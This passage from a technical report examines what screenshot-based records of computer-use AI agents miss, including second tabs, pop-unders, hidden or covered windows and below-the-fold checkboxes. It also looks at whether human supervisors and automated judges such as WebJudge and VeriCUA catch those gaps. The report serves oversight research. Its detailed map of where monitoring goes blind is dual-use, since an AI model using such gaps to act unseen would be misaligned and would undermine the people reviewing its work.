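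A page can still change between the capture and the click, for example if a price updates. For this reason, OpenAI's sample code checks its target again immediately before clicking. A recorder could also check the total and the selected options, and take a new capture if they had changed. The check has to run before each action, not just before each group of actions, because an agent that ticks a box and places the order in a single group would otherwise submit a page that differs from the one in the record.

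## What goes unrecorded when a page opens other tabs?

Even a full-page capture covers only one tab. If a click opens a second tab, the recorder may stay on the first and miss an offer that loads in the second, or switch to the second and miss what happens in the first. The images look normal either way, so a reviewer has little reason to suspect a gap.

### How a second tab opens

A link or form can open a new tab if its code includes `target="_blank"`. Scripts can also open one by calling `window.open()`, which, according to MDN's *Window*, opens a tab by default, or a small separate window if the script asks for a pop-up. The pop-ups in SusBench, by contrast, were overlays inside the page, which an ordinary screenshot includes.

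A website can also name a tab and reuse it. If a tab named "offers" is already open, the next link that targets that name loads there instead of in a new tab. MDN recommends this to avoid clutter, and its sample code uses a separate command to bring the reused tab to the front. Without that command, the tab could load a new page while staying in the background.

A pop-under is a window that opens behind the current one. Traditionally, a page opens a pop-up and immediately returns focus to the original window. In a variant, the requested page opens in a new tab while a script loads an advertisement in the old one.

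According to MDN, browsers require a new pop-up to be at least 100 pixels wide and tall and to open entirely on the screen. A pop-under can meet both requirements and still be hidden behind a larger window, although the tutorial site JavaScript.info concludes that a script can't create an invisible window.

### What pop-up blockers let through

Browsers try to block pop-ups that the user didn't trigger. A script has to open the window in direct response to user input, and each window needs its own click or key press. MDN's *Transient activation* explains that such input gives the page a permission that expires after a while and that `window.open()` can use up. Moving the mouse or turning its wheel doesn't grant this permission.

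A browser's pop-up blocker lets a page open a tab when an agent clicks "Continue", but not when the agent scrolls with the wheel. The blocker can't detect whether the new tab is related to the button.

The limit of one window per click may also have gaps. In late 2024, Mozilla's developers were still working on a change that would make Firefox use up a click's permission to open a window when a link or form opens a new tab. Without that change, a page could presumably use one click to open two tabs, one through a link and another through a script.

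### When the recorder stays with the old tab

Chromium's documentation defines a developer tools session as a program's connection to one target, such as a tab. Opening another tab doesn't move that connection.

Selenium's *Working with windows and tabs*, a guide to another browser automation library, explains that a new tab comes to the front of the screen, but the library doesn't detect which tab is active. The screenshot command keeps capturing the old tab until the developer's program switches to the new one.

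Google's sample code creates one page object at the start and uses it for every later step. If clicking "Continue" opened a second tab, the model would keep receiving images of the first.

Playwright treats every tab as if it were the focused one, so a program can click in a background tab and take a screenshot of it without bringing it to the front. Nothing in the screenshot shows that a different tab was on the screen.

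*Playwright MCP Popup Window Workaround*, an unnamed developer's project note, describes a website that opened its Google login in a pop-up. The agent could see only the original page through its tools, and a command meant to switch to the new tab timed out. The developer worked around this by intercepting the login address and opening it directly. This is one anecdote, and the failure was easy to notice because the agent couldn't log in. An unwanted offer in another tab is easier to miss because the agent can finish its task without seeing it.

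### When the recorder follows the new tab

Selenium's `newWindow` command opens a tab and switches to it automatically, and a developer can write a program that switches whenever a new tab appears. Screenshots then no longer show the old tab, even if it later displays an order confirmation or a message that the payment failed.

A new page with access to `window.opener` can also send the tab that opened it to a different address. *Accessibility of window.opener navigation* gives the harmless example of a help window that takes the user to the right part of an app, and notes that a sighted person may see the old tab change but a screen reader doesn't announce it. An agent that receives only captures of the new tab would similarly miss the change.

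### What hidden tabs keep doing

Chrome slows hidden tabs down but usually lets them run. Chrome for Developers' *Background tabs in chrome 57* describes the limits that applied in 2017:

- Chrome stopped calling `requestAnimationFrame`, which pages use to draw animations.
- Each timer ran at most once a second.
- After 10 seconds in the background, a tab's timers shared a budget that grew by 0.01 seconds of running time per second. A task that took 50 milliseconds used up five seconds' worth.

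These limits would barely delay a script that waits 30 seconds and then submits a form, because submitting a form takes very little processing.

Chrome can also freeze a hidden tab, which stops its timers. Since February 2025, it has done this in Energy Saver mode to tabs that use a lot of processing power (Chrome for Developers, 2025). Tabs linked through `window.open()` can belong to one group, and Chrome freezes the group only when every page in it has been hidden and silent for more than five minutes. An offer in such a group would keep running as long as the page that opened it was on the screen.

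When memory is short, Chrome may discard a tab. The title and icon stay in the tab strip, but the page itself is gone until the user returns and Chrome reloads it, according to Chrome for Developers' *What developers need to know about Chrome's Memory and Energy Saver modes*. Chrome for Developers' *Page Lifecycle API* says that no event fires at the moment of the discard, though the reloaded page can check `document.wasDiscarded`. A screenshot taken after the reload shows a new copy of the page, in which a box that someone had unticked could be ticked again.

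### A subscription offer in the second tab

Suppose the shop's final review page has a "Continue" button that places the order and opens a second tab offering membership in a delivery club for $9 a month. The box to join is already ticked, and a script submits the form after 30 seconds unless someone unticks it. The agent's tool stays on the first tab.

| Time after the click | First tab | Second tab, in front on the screen |
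|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Review page | Opens blank |
| 1 second | Confirmation page is loading | Offer appears with its box ticked |
| 3 seconds | Order confirmation, which the tool captures | Offer is still waiting |
| 5 seconds | Agent reports that the order is complete | Offer is still waiting |
| 31 seconds | Order confirmation | Script has submitted the form, and a welcome page appears |
| 40 seconds | Developer's program closes the browser | Closes too |

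The agent's report is correct as far as the order goes, but the user now has a subscription as well. How much of this a reviewer could discover depends on the kind of record:

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Page captures from a tool that stays with the first tab | The review page and the confirmation |
| Page captures from a tool that follows the new tab | The review page and the offer with its ticked box, but not the confirmation |
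| Desktop capture at 3 seconds | The offer, and perhaps the first tab's title |
| Video of the whole screen | The review page, the offer and the welcome page, but not the confirmation |
| Page text from the first tab | The text of the review page and the confirmation |
| Action log | A click on "Continue" |

Page text could reveal a box below the fold, but it doesn't help here because the tool takes both the text and the screenshot from the first tab. A hybrid agent would therefore miss the offer just as a screenshot-only agent would.

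If the offer had opened in a tab behind the first one, the desktop screenshot would show the confirmation and, at most, the second tab's title, even though the timer would still be running.

When the browser closes also matters. If the developer's program had closed it after 20 seconds, the form would never have gone through. The captures from the first tab would be identical either way, so they wouldn't show whether the user was now paying $9 a month.

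### How agent products handle tabs

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, limits its Chrome extension to tabs that the user has shared. In its 2026.8.1 release, browser actions also stay with their intended tab, which should prevent the agent from typing into the wrong page when the user switches tabs. But if sharing a tab doesn't also share the tabs it opens, the agent couldn't access the club offer. A desktop panel lets the user open the machine where a session is running, and view-only sessions reject input.

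Because Anthropic's Chrome extension keeps working while the user is in another tab, the user may not be watching when an offer appears.

One of OpenAI's samples gives the agent a whole Linux desktop, which the user can watch and control through a viewer. If a browser on that desktop opened the offer in the foreground, the user would see it and it would appear in the agent's next screenshot.

For GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI recommends having the model write scripts that the developer's program runs. One script can combine several actions, so it could open a tab, click something there and close the tab before the next screenshot. The developer would need to save the script and its output to know that the tab had existed.

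### Logging tab events

A recorder can ask the browser to report changes to its tabs. The main calls in three common tools are:

| Purpose | Chrome DevTools Protocol | Playwright | Selenium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a new tab | `Target.setDiscoverTargets`, then listen for `Target.targetCreated` | `context.on('page')` | Compare lists of window handles |
| Detect a closed tab | `Target.targetDestroyed` | `page.on('close')` | Compare lists of window handles |
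| Capture a particular tab | `Target.attachToTarget`, then `Page.captureScreenshot` | `page.screenshot()` on that page | Switch to the tab, then take a screenshot |
| List the open tabs | `Target.getTargets` | `context.pages()` | `getWindowHandles()` |

In the club example, a log of these events would show a new tab opening within a second of the click on "Continue". Chrome DevTools lists an `openerId` field that identifies the tab that opened the new one. An experimental field, `canAccessOpener`, shows whether the new page has access to the old one, so a developer would know that the first tab might change.

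The new tab's address may be blank at first, so the recorder also needs `Target.targetInfoChanged`, which reports later changes to a tab's details. That event could reveal a page loading in a reused tab, where there is no new tab to detect. It could also report the change from the offer to the welcome page at 31 seconds, which might be the only sign in the log that the form went through. If the shop showed the welcome message without changing the address or title, the log might not record the message at all.

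Tab activation is harder to track. The protocol has a command to activate a tab, `Target.activateTarget`, but none of its tab events fires when a tab comes to the front. Chrome's extension interface has an event for this, `chrome.tabs.onActivated`. Without an extension, a recorder can add a script to each page that listens for `visibilitychange`.

That signal is ambiguous, because a page also becomes hidden when someone minimizes the browser or, under the W3C rules, when the lock screen appears. It may also be unreliable under Playwright, which makes background tabs behave as if they were in front.

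A tab that opens and closes quickly can disappear before the recorder captures it. The `waitForDebuggerOnStart` option of the protocol's `Target.setAutoAttach` command pauses each new related target until the recorder resumes it. This gives the recorder time to connect but slightly delays the page. The event log still wouldn't show that the offer's box was ticked, so the recorder also needs to capture an image or the page's structure.

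### Capturing every tab

With Playwright, a program can loop through `context.pages()` and take a screenshot of each page. In the club example, screenshots of every page at 3 seconds would show both the confirmation and the ticked box.

Playwright's screenshot tool for agents captures only the current page, so an agent that takes its own screenshots has to select each tab before capturing it. It then has to return to the tab where it was working, or its next action could go to the wrong page.

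Capturing five tabs at every step of a 50-step task would produce 250 images instead of 50. It takes fewer images to capture each new tab once it has loaded, then all tabs before an order or payment and again at the end.

An ordinary capture of the second tab would still miss the club's box if it were below the fold. A hidden page that relies on `requestAnimationFrame` may also look unfinished. `Page.bringToFront`, which activates the tab according to React Native's protocol reference, might fix the image but could also restart activity the page had paused.

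The tabs also aren't captured at the same moment. If each capture takes a fifth of a second, the last of five tabs is captured 0.8 seconds after the first. A price could change in that time, so each image needs its own timestamp.

Privacy is a bigger concern when an agent works in someone's everyday browser. Capturing every tab could save the user's email or bank balance along with the shop's page. A recorder could capture only the tabs the agent uses and any tabs opened from them, which can be found using `openerId`.

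### Listing the tabs at the end

The simplest remedy is to save a list of open tabs before the session ends. Playwright's *Tabs* documents a `tab-list` command that prints each tab's title and address and marks the active one. For the club example, the list might look like this:

- Tab 0: "Order confirmed", `shop.example/thanks`
- Tab 1: "Welcome to the club", `shop.example/club/welcome` (active)

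A reviewer who saw only images of the first tab would learn from this list that something else had happened. They still wouldn't know what the offer said or that its box was ticked in advance, because the welcome page had replaced the offer. Opening the saved address later might not help, since the shop may have changed the page or may require a login.

The list of open tabs needs a matching list from the start of the session so that a reviewer can tell which tabs the user already had open. Selenium's sample code avoids this problem by checking that only one window is open before it clicks the link that opens another.

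A list of open tabs made at the end also leaves out any tab that has already closed. Browsers generally let a script close a tab that a script opened, so the club page could submit its form and then close itself. The list would then contain only the order confirmation. The record of opened and closed tabs would still show the second tab, if the recorder was already tracking tabs when it opened.

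## What goes unrecorded behind the active window or on another display?

A log of tabs covers only the browser. An agent that controls a whole desktop can also start other programs, and their windows may open behind the browser or on a second display. The operating system usually keeps a complete picture of a covered window, which a recorder can save by capturing the window directly. Minimized windows are harder to capture. A recorder that saves every window also saves things the user never meant to share.

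### How a desktop stacks its windows

Before Windows Vista, overlapping windows painted into the same area of memory. When one window covered another, the covered part was lost until its program repainted it. Microsoft's *The Desktop Window Manager* explains that each window now draws into its own off-screen memory, and a system service combines the results into the image on the display. Linux desktops adopted a similar design. *Programmatic Update*, a 2004 slide about the X11 display system, describes applications drawing only off-screen while a "compositing manager" draws the screen.

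A capture can copy either the combined image or one window's separate picture. Suppose a browser fills the first display with an installer behind it, and a music player is open on the second display:

- A capture of the browser window contains the browser and nothing else.
- A capture of the first display contains the browser and perhaps a taskbar.
- A capture of both displays adds the music player.

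None of these shows the installer. Only a capture of the installer's own window would.

### Prompts outside the page

A page capture leaves out the prompt that appears when a website requests the user's location or permission to send notifications, because the browser draws it outside the page. It also leaves out the window for choosing a file to give the site, which the operating system usually provides.

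If an agent uploads a document, the next page capture may show the name `passport.pdf`, but not the folder it came from or the similar files beside it. If an agent accepts a site's request to send notifications, the page may look the same as before. To see the request, a reviewer would need the action log or a desktop capture taken while it was open.

Apple's *Take ScreenCaptureKit to the next level* (2022) explains that capturing a single window on a Mac leaves out that program's pop-ups and child windows. A browser prompt that opens as a separate window would be missing from an image that seems to show the entire browser.

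### What each system can capture

ScreenCaptureKit, Apple's screen-capture interface for the Mac, delivers a window's full content even when the window is covered by another, off the screen or on another display. If the user minimizes the window, the stream pauses until the window is open again. A recorder that keeps repeating the last image would make the minimized window look idle.

Since 2019, Windows programs have been able to request capture of a particular window or monitor, according to Microsoft's *New Ways to do Screen Capture* (2019). Microsoft's *Screen capture*, the current guide to this interface, doesn't mention minimized windows, so the best evidence comes from users of OBS, a recording and streaming program. In *Window capture does not update when minimized*, IronGaze described a music player that kept showing the old song in the capture after being minimized. Another user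 replied that OBS can capture a window behind others, but most programs stop updating their picture when minimized. A reply in another OBS thread, *Window capture of covered window*, adds that some programs also stop drawing when other windows cover them completely. The capture would then succeed but show an old picture.

On Linux, access to covered and minimized windows depends on the display system. Under the older X11 system, a program can usually read the stored picture of a covered window, but a minimized window usually has none. Under Wayland, its replacement, programs normally have to ask the desktop for access, and the user picks a screen or window from a list. The desktop software then determines what a program can capture from a covered or minimized window.

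| System | Covered window | Minimized window | Window on another display |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS, ScreenCaptureKit | Yes, in full | No new images until it reopens | Yes |
| Windows, Windows.Graphics.Capture | Usually, but the picture may be old | Usually no new images, according to users | Yes, if the recorder requests that window |
| Linux, X11 | Usually | Usually not | Yes |
| Linux, Wayland | Depends on the desktop | Depends on the desktop | Yes, if the user can select it |

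These answers apply to captures of individual windows, not whole displays. Apple has since added screenshots that span several displays, but they still show only what is in front on each one.

A program can also hide its windows from captures. Windows has long let programs make their windows appear black in captures, to protect films and other content. Microsoft later added a setting that removes a window from captures entirely, intended for uses such as hiding a screen recorder's own buttons. An installer that used this setting would be missing from a desktop capture even while it was in front, with no visible sign that it had been there.

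### Agents on the user's own desktop

Anthropic announced in *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) that its agent could work directly on a user's screen. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the agent works in background windows by default on recent Macs, so the user can keep using the computer. It asks permission before using each program.

That permission limits what the agent can see more reliably than what it can cause. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that clicks a link in an email program, which opens the page in Chrome. If the user hasn't approved Chrome, Anthropic can keep the agent from seeing the new window but can't stop the page from opening, so the agent's screenshots leave out a change it made to the desktop.

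Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* explains that when the agent takes control, the command-line version hides all programs the user hasn't approved, then restores them at the end of the turn. The terminal stays on the screen for the user to watch, but the software removes it from the screenshots. Even with other programs hidden, one approved window can still cover another.

OpenAI's Codex gained its own cursor on the Mac in April 2026 and can run several agents at once while the user works, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Codex Update Adds Computer Use, Image Generation, and Memory on Mac* (2026). OpenAI asks for screen-recording permission so that Codex can see "the target app". If each agent's record covers only its own target app, it may miss changes another agent makes elsewhere on the desktop.

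Codex can also work while the Mac is locked and its screen is off. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) describes a picture of a locked Mac with a message that Codex is using it. A person at the computer would see that message instead of the work, and a separate program recording the display would presumably record the same thing. In that case, the only images of the work would be the captures that Codex takes of each program.

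### Agents with a desktop of their own

Anthropic's reference setup and OpenAI's Linux sample run the agent on a virtual desktop, so screenshots don't include the user's own windows. The screenshots still miss anything behind the agent's front window.

Microsoft is testing a third arrangement, in which the agent works in a separate Windows session on the user's computer. The agent has its own account and desktop, and *Securing AI agents on Windows* (Microsoft, 2025) says the agent has limited access to what the user is doing. Because the sessions are separate, a user who tries to shut down the computer may see a warning that "someone else" is still using it, according to *Experimental Agentic Features* (Microsoft, 2025).

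The two sessions are still connected through files. With the user's consent, an agent can read and change files in six common folders, including Documents and Downloads. If it edits a spreadsheet the user has open, the change may appear on the user's desktop, which screenshots of the agent's session don't capture. Those screenshots probably also miss the user's answer to the consent prompt, because Windows has to show the prompt to the user, not the agent.

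Microsoft says that agents must be able to produce logs of their activities, and that Windows should be able to check those activities against a log that reveals tampering. This design principle applies to an experimental feature that is off by default, and it doesn't require the log to include windows hidden behind others.

### An installer behind the browser

Suppose a user asks an agent to install a free photo editor on a Windows computer. The agent downloads the installer in a maximized browser and opens it from the browser's download list, but the installer's dialog appears behind the browser. The dialog has an "Install" button and a ticked box that adds a search toolbar. The editor installs for one user only, so Windows doesn't ask for an administrator's approval.

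A screenshot-only agent would get another screenshot of the browser. It might open the file again or tell the user that the installer had failed. If it noticed a new taskbar button and clicked it, the dialog would come to the front and the next screenshot would show the ticked box.

An agent that uses accessibility tools could finish the installation without bringing the dialog forward. It could list the running programs, request the installer's controls as text and press "Install" directly. Every desktop screenshot would still show the browser, but the computer would now have both the editor and the toolbar.

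| Record | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Page capture | The download page |
| Capture of the browser window | The download page and the browser's toolbar |
| Capture of the display | The browser and perhaps a taskbar button for the installer |
| Capture of the installer's window | The dialog with its ticked box |
| Log of windows | "Photo Editor Setup" opened, never came to the front, and closed 41 seconds later |
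| Accessibility tree of the installer | The box's label and the fact that it was ticked |

The text the model received is the most important record for judging the agent. If that text included the ticked box, the agent ignored the toolbar, but if the software cut the box when shortening the text, the agent couldn't have noticed it. The image of the installer's window can't show which happened, because the model didn't receive it.

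### Capturing every window

A recorder could capture most of this missing content by saving each window separately. Apple's engineers demonstrated the method with a menu that shows live thumbnails of the user's windows. Their program lists the windows and captures each one in a separate stream at five images per second.

The sample code needs changes before it could be used for recording. It lists only on-screen windows, which leaves out minimized ones. Its thumbnails are 284 by 182 pixels, too small to read a checkbox. It also builds the list only once, so a recorder would have to check again for windows that open later, including child windows. Listing every window brings in menu-bar icons, the wallpaper and other items few users would call windows. The developer has to filter these out without losing untitled dialogs.

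Logging the windows takes less work. For each window, the Mac interface supplies the identifier, title, position, owning program and status (on screen or minimized). A recorder can save this list whenever it changes, along with which window has keyboard focus. The log would show when the installer opened and closed even if every image capture failed.

*Activity Frames* (Iyamu, 2026) describes a similar log of a person's own computer use. The recorder saves an entry when the person clicks or switches programs, when the screen changes, and after about 30 seconds without input. Each entry has the time, program, window title and, for browsers, the web address. The recorder also stores the accessibility tree and keeps a separate stream for each monitor.

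Two of Iyamu's rules would be useful for agents. Every summary must list what the recorder can't see, and a reader must treat a gap in the recording as unknown time, not as time when nothing happened. However, the entries follow the program in use, so an installer that never came to the front might have no entry of its own. An agent's log therefore also needs to record windows opening and closing.

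The recorder has to request accessibility trees for covered windows as well. The TACTILE tools from Liu and colleagues read one program at a time, normally the active one. Their detailed log would contain the browser's controls throughout the installation unless the agent asked about the installer. A covered window's tree is usually available, because screen readers don't depend on which window is in front, but it too can be out of date.

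### Storage for an hour

A recorder that saved five windows every five seconds would capture them 720 times an hour, producing 3,600 images. Iyamu's recorder ran at close to that pace, with a median gap of 6.1 seconds between entries.

A full screenshot of a 16-inch MacBook Pro is 3456 by 2234 pixels, according to Anthropic, whose software reduces it to about 1372 by 887 for the model. The estimates below assume that each window fills the display and that images compress to 0.2 bytes per pixel. Windows full of photographs would need more storage, and small dialogs much less.

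| What the recorder saves | Images | Full size | Reduced size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display every five seconds | 720 | 1.1 GB | 175 MB |
| Five windows every five seconds | 3,600 | 5.6 GB | 876 MB |
| Five windows, but only when they change | 800 | 1.2 GB | 195 MB |

The last row assumes that the front window changes every time and each of the other four changes 20 times in the hour. ScreenCaptureKit marks which parts of an image have changed, so a recorder can skip the rest. Under these assumptions, recording the four extra windows adds only about a tenth to the total for recording the display.

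The reduced images would probably be good enough for a reviewer, because a checkbox 32 pixels wide on the full-size capture would still be about 13 pixels wide.

Saving text with the screenshots takes little extra storage. Iyamu's recordings have about 77 interface elements per entry. If each element takes 200 bytes, as I assume, saving a tree of them with all 3,600 images would add about 55 MB before compression. The log of windows would add a few kilobytes.

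Storage is a weak reason not to record every window. An hour of reduced images at the fixed rate takes less than a gigabyte, and a developer could delete most of them after the user has checked the result.

### The user's private windows

Privacy is a much better reason not to record background windows. In the five-window example at the fixed rate, four-fifths of the images show windows behind the one in use. On a person's own desktop, those images could show medical letters, bank statements or messages from people who never agreed to any recording.

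Anthropic already warns that its agent can see personal information on the screen or in approved programs, and advises users to close sensitive files first. Multi-window capture makes that advice harder to follow, because putting another window in front of a bank statement no longer hides it. The images may also be kept after the session and shown to reviewers the user has never met.

Where the task allows it, giving the agent a dedicated display or session is the strongest answer to the privacy problem. The recorder can then save every window, because the user's own windows are kept separate. The record may still contain private material that the agent needed, such as a delivery address, but not an unrelated chat. This setup is less convenient, since the agent may have to log in to accounts again and can't continue work in a program the user already has open.

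A list of permitted programs is better for work on the user's own desktop. On a Mac, the developer can choose a display, name the programs to include and make exceptions for particular windows. New windows from those programs appear in the capture automatically. But one permitted program can still cover another in a combined image, so the recorder should capture their windows separately.

In the installer example, the list would make the recorder leave out the window that mattered, because a user who approved the browser would have had no reason to list an installer that wasn't on the computer yet. Anthropic's example of a link that opens in Chrome has the same problem. The list is also too broad for a browser, because the shop and the user's email may be in two windows of the same program.

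Logging only window titles would have recorded the installer but not its ticked box. Titles expose much less than images do, but they can still reveal private information. An email window's title may include a message's subject, and a document's title may name a client or an illness. Iyamu's format omits typed text unless the user chooses to include it, but it keeps titles and web addresses.

For agents on a user's own desktop, I would combine the last two methods. The recorder would save images and text from permitted programs, and only the program's name and the times for everything else. If the agent started a new program, the recorder would treat it as permitted for that session and save its windows from the moment they opened. That rule would record the installer but not a chat window that happened to open at the same time. It would miss a window that an already running program opened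 in response to the agent, as Chrome does with the email link. The software should then stop and ask the user whether to record the window.

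## Do reviewers and automated judges notice what the captures missed?

People and automated judges tend to miss what a recorder leaves out when it saves only the active screen. People sometimes notice that an agent skipped something, but they can't tell from the images what it skipped. A judge that can open the live application afterwards gets more verdicts right, as long as the evidence still exists.

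### People supervising an agent

After testing agents on their own, Tang and colleagues gave the same 16 mock websites to 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching a recording of it at work, next to its written plan. They could pause the recording, let it play to approve Operator's actions, or skip the task to object. Nobody told them the study was about dark patterns.

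These supervisors couldn't scroll down in a recorded video, so they were in much the same position as someone who reviews a session afterwards. The table shows how often people avoided five of the patterns.

| Dark pattern | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked advertising box | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Extra item added to the cart | 70.0% | 100% |
| Data-sharing statement in plain view | 25.0% | 50.0% |
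| Data-sharing clause deep in a terms box | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only looked compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage covers only about 11 people. The percentages for the pre-ticked box are consistent with 4 of 12 people and 8 of 10, and those for the buried clause with 2 of 10 and 4 of 12. If those counts are right, the improvement for the box is barely significant (p ≈ 0.04), before any correction for testing 16 patterns. The improvement for the clause could easily be chance. Tang and colleagues say supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show higher avoidance in 10, no change in 4 and lower avoidance in 2.

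Operator's requests for confirmation may explain part of the difference between the box and the clause. It paused to ask the user on both sites, and the supervisors almost always looked closely when it did. A pause gives people time to notice a ticked box on the screen, but it doesn't reveal a clause that the agent hasn't scrolled to. Visibility can't be the whole explanation, since half the supervisors also accepted the statement that was in plain view.

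Some people stopped the task because Operator had not scrolled through the terms. Tang and colleagues counted this as avoiding the pattern, even if the person never learned what the clause said. That is a sensible way to treat unread terms, but every site in the study contained a trap, so we can't tell from the results how often such caution would block a harmless subscription.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Two participants looked only at the tab the agent had opened and missed the options in other tabs. Four others admitted looking only at the item the agent chose. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. They still avoided more traps when supervising, mostly by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected.

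Thirteen people said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Tang and colleagues recommend that confirmation requests show which parts of the page the agent read and which options it considered. At the hypothetical checkout, the user would then see that the agent had read only the top sixth of the page.

### How automated judges choose images

An automated judge is a model that classifies an agent's trajectory as a success or failure. Developers use these judges to compare agents and choose training examples. A long session can produce hundreds of screenshots, so a judge often receives only some of them.

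Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe three common ways to choose:

- **All of them, up to a limit.** The judge for WebVoyager, a test of web agents, receives every screenshot, or the last 30 if there are more. It also gets the agent's final answer but not its list of actions.
- **The last few.** Some judges look only at the end of the session.
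- **The most relevant.** A judge called WebJudge scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It gets the list of actions but not the final answer.

Any of these methods can discard a useful image. Suppose an agent takes 50 screenshots and the insurance box appears only in the twelfth. A judge that receives only the last 30 won't get that screenshot. A judge that ranks images may also drop it, because an insurance box can look irrelevant to a request to buy headphones.

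Rosset and colleagues built a judge that considers every screenshot separately for each part of the task:

1. A model writes a list of success criteria from the user's request, before it has any information about what the agent did.
2. It scores every screenshot against every criterion.
3. It selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and extracts the evidence from them.
4. It scores the agent on each criterion. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's own account, the screenshot takes precedence.
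5. It makes a separate pass to look for side effects the user didn't ask for.
6. It rules on whether the user got what they wanted.

With 50 screenshots and four criteria, the model would assign 200 relevance scores. If it kept three images per criterion, it would examine at most 12 closely, and these could come from any part of the session.

The pass for side effects matters most for add-ons, because a list of criteria can't anticipate everything an agent might do wrong. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who asked for a product and also got a warranty. They count that as a failed outcome, even if the agent did the rest of the task well.

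The paper's judge rarely passed failed sessions. The summary puts its false-positive rate near zero, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and at least 22% for WebJudge. The introduction gives different figures, a fall from over 30% to between 1% and 8%. The judge also agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement while allowing for chance, was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement.

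Better image selection accounts for only part of the gain in agreement. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gain to better criteria, and they list a different model for each judge: GPT-4o for WebVoyager's, o4-mini for WebJudge and GPT-5.2 for their own.

### Images that nobody took

The relevance scores form a grid with one row for each screenshot and one column for each criterion. A part of the page that no screenshot shows has no row, so the judge can't select it. In the hypothetical checkout, every method of choosing images would give the judge the same two screenshots, neither of which shows the insurance box.

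Ranking can even hide what the captures missed, because one image always ranks first. If the model were asked for the best evidence that the order contains only the requested item, it would return one of the two screenshots, even if it proved very little. A minimum score, like the one WebJudge uses, at least makes it possible to reject every image.

If the confirmation shows the order's total, the judge might still notice that it is too high. Otherwise, the search for side effects finds nothing, and the judge may pass an order that includes a policy the user never wanted.

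### Judges that inspect the computer afterwards

Two systems from 2026, both named VeriCUA, try to find missing evidence by inspecting the application after the agent has finished.

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two parts. A judge reads the request, the list of actions and the latest screenshots, then marks each success criterion as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If the judge can't reach a verdict, a second model called the probe operates the application to look for the missing evidence. The probe can do this twice, with up to 15 actions each time. Its instructions are to inspect the agent's work without completing or repairing it.

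Wang and colleagues trained the judge to decide what to check and when to stop. If a user wants notes on every slide, for example, the judge can stop at the first slide without notes, because that slide proves the agent failed. To confirm that the agent succeeded, the judge has to check every slide.

They also examined 33 desktop cases in which the recorded trajectory didn't show the state that decided the outcome, but the probe could still reach it. In one, the user wanted to turn off a presentation program's Presenter Console. The trained judge told the probe to look under Tools and then Options, and the probe found the setting in two steps. When another judge named only the condition to check, the probe gave up after nine steps.

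Across the 33 cases, 61.9% of the probe's actions went directly toward relevant evidence when the trained judge gave the instructions, compared with 47.6% when an untrained GPT-5.4 did. Aimless scrolling and waiting fell from 16.2% to 5.5%. The search was more efficient, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 33 verdicts were correct.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores the application before writing its criteria, to find, for instance, where a notes program stores its files. It can then read files and databases directly as well as look at the screen. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown and links each finding to the observation behind it. The system can use an agent's statement that it has finished to decide where to look, but can't mark a requirement as met on that statement alone.

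In one case, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three clips. Sun and colleagues' system found the extra clips in the phone's media storage and failed the session, but two other judges passed it.

The table shows how often verdicts matched each test's official result. For Wang and colleagues, the middle column gives the best of three judges that read only the record. For Sun and colleagues, it gives a model that received only the final screenshot.

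| Test | Record only | With later inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, desktop | 71.5% | 82.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, mobile | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, web | 57.8% | 62.8% |
| Sun and colleagues, Android | 78.4% | 90.5% |
| Sun and colleagues, desktop | 73.4% | 79.5% |
| Sun and colleagues, scientific software | 71.6% | 86.4% |

The columns differ in training as well as inspection, because Wang and colleagues' judge was trained for the job. Switching inspection off in the same system is a better test of its effect. Their trained judge agreed with the official desktop results 74.1% of the time without the probe and 82.0% with it, so access to the live application raised agreement by about eight percentage points. On websites, the full system was still wrong more than a third of the time.

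The official results contain errors too. Sun and colleagues' system appeared to wrongly pass 28 desktop sessions, but they say the official checker was at fault in about 18 of them.

### When it is too late to look

Sun and colleagues also tested their system on recordings alone. It still beat the other judges on all five sets of recordings, but by only 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points. On one set of web tasks, it could settle 33% of the tasks from the evidence in screenshots alone, and 75% when the recordings also included accessibility trees. Overall accuracy was 80.0% in both cases, because the system guesses when it can't settle a task.

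Reviewers can't inspect what the screenshots missed once the developer has deleted the virtual machine or the website has removed the page. Replaying the agent's actions may not help. Wang and colleagues note that a replay can end in a different state, and that two sessions with identical screenshots can differ in ways the screenshots don't show, such as unsaved edits. For their main tests, they kept only trajectories that gave the same result in six replays, which probably excluded many of the sessions that are hardest to check.

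Inspection can also change the evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the probe alters the application despite its instructions. Sun and colleagues limit their system to a fixed list of read-only commands and compare the stored data before and after each check. That is safer in a dispute, but it requires access to the machine's files, which an online shop doesn't give its customers.

Even a successful inspection may answer only part of the question. In the report's three invented cases, a judge with access could learn the following:

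| Session | What later inspection could find | What it probably couldn't find |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout with insurance | The policy in the order history | That the shop had ticked the box, and how far down the page it was |
| Delivery club in a second tab | An active membership for $9 a month | The offer page and its 30-second timer |
| Photo editor installer | The toolbar among the installed programs | The dialog with the ticked box |

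Inspection is therefore good for finding out what the agent bought or installed, but much worse for finding out what the page showed beforehand, which a capture could have recorded. To tell whether the agent installed the toolbar, the judge would also need a list of programs from before the session, since the user might have installed it months earlier. Sun and colleagues save a copy of the stored data before each Android session for this reason.

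### Whether the answer rests on what the agent saw

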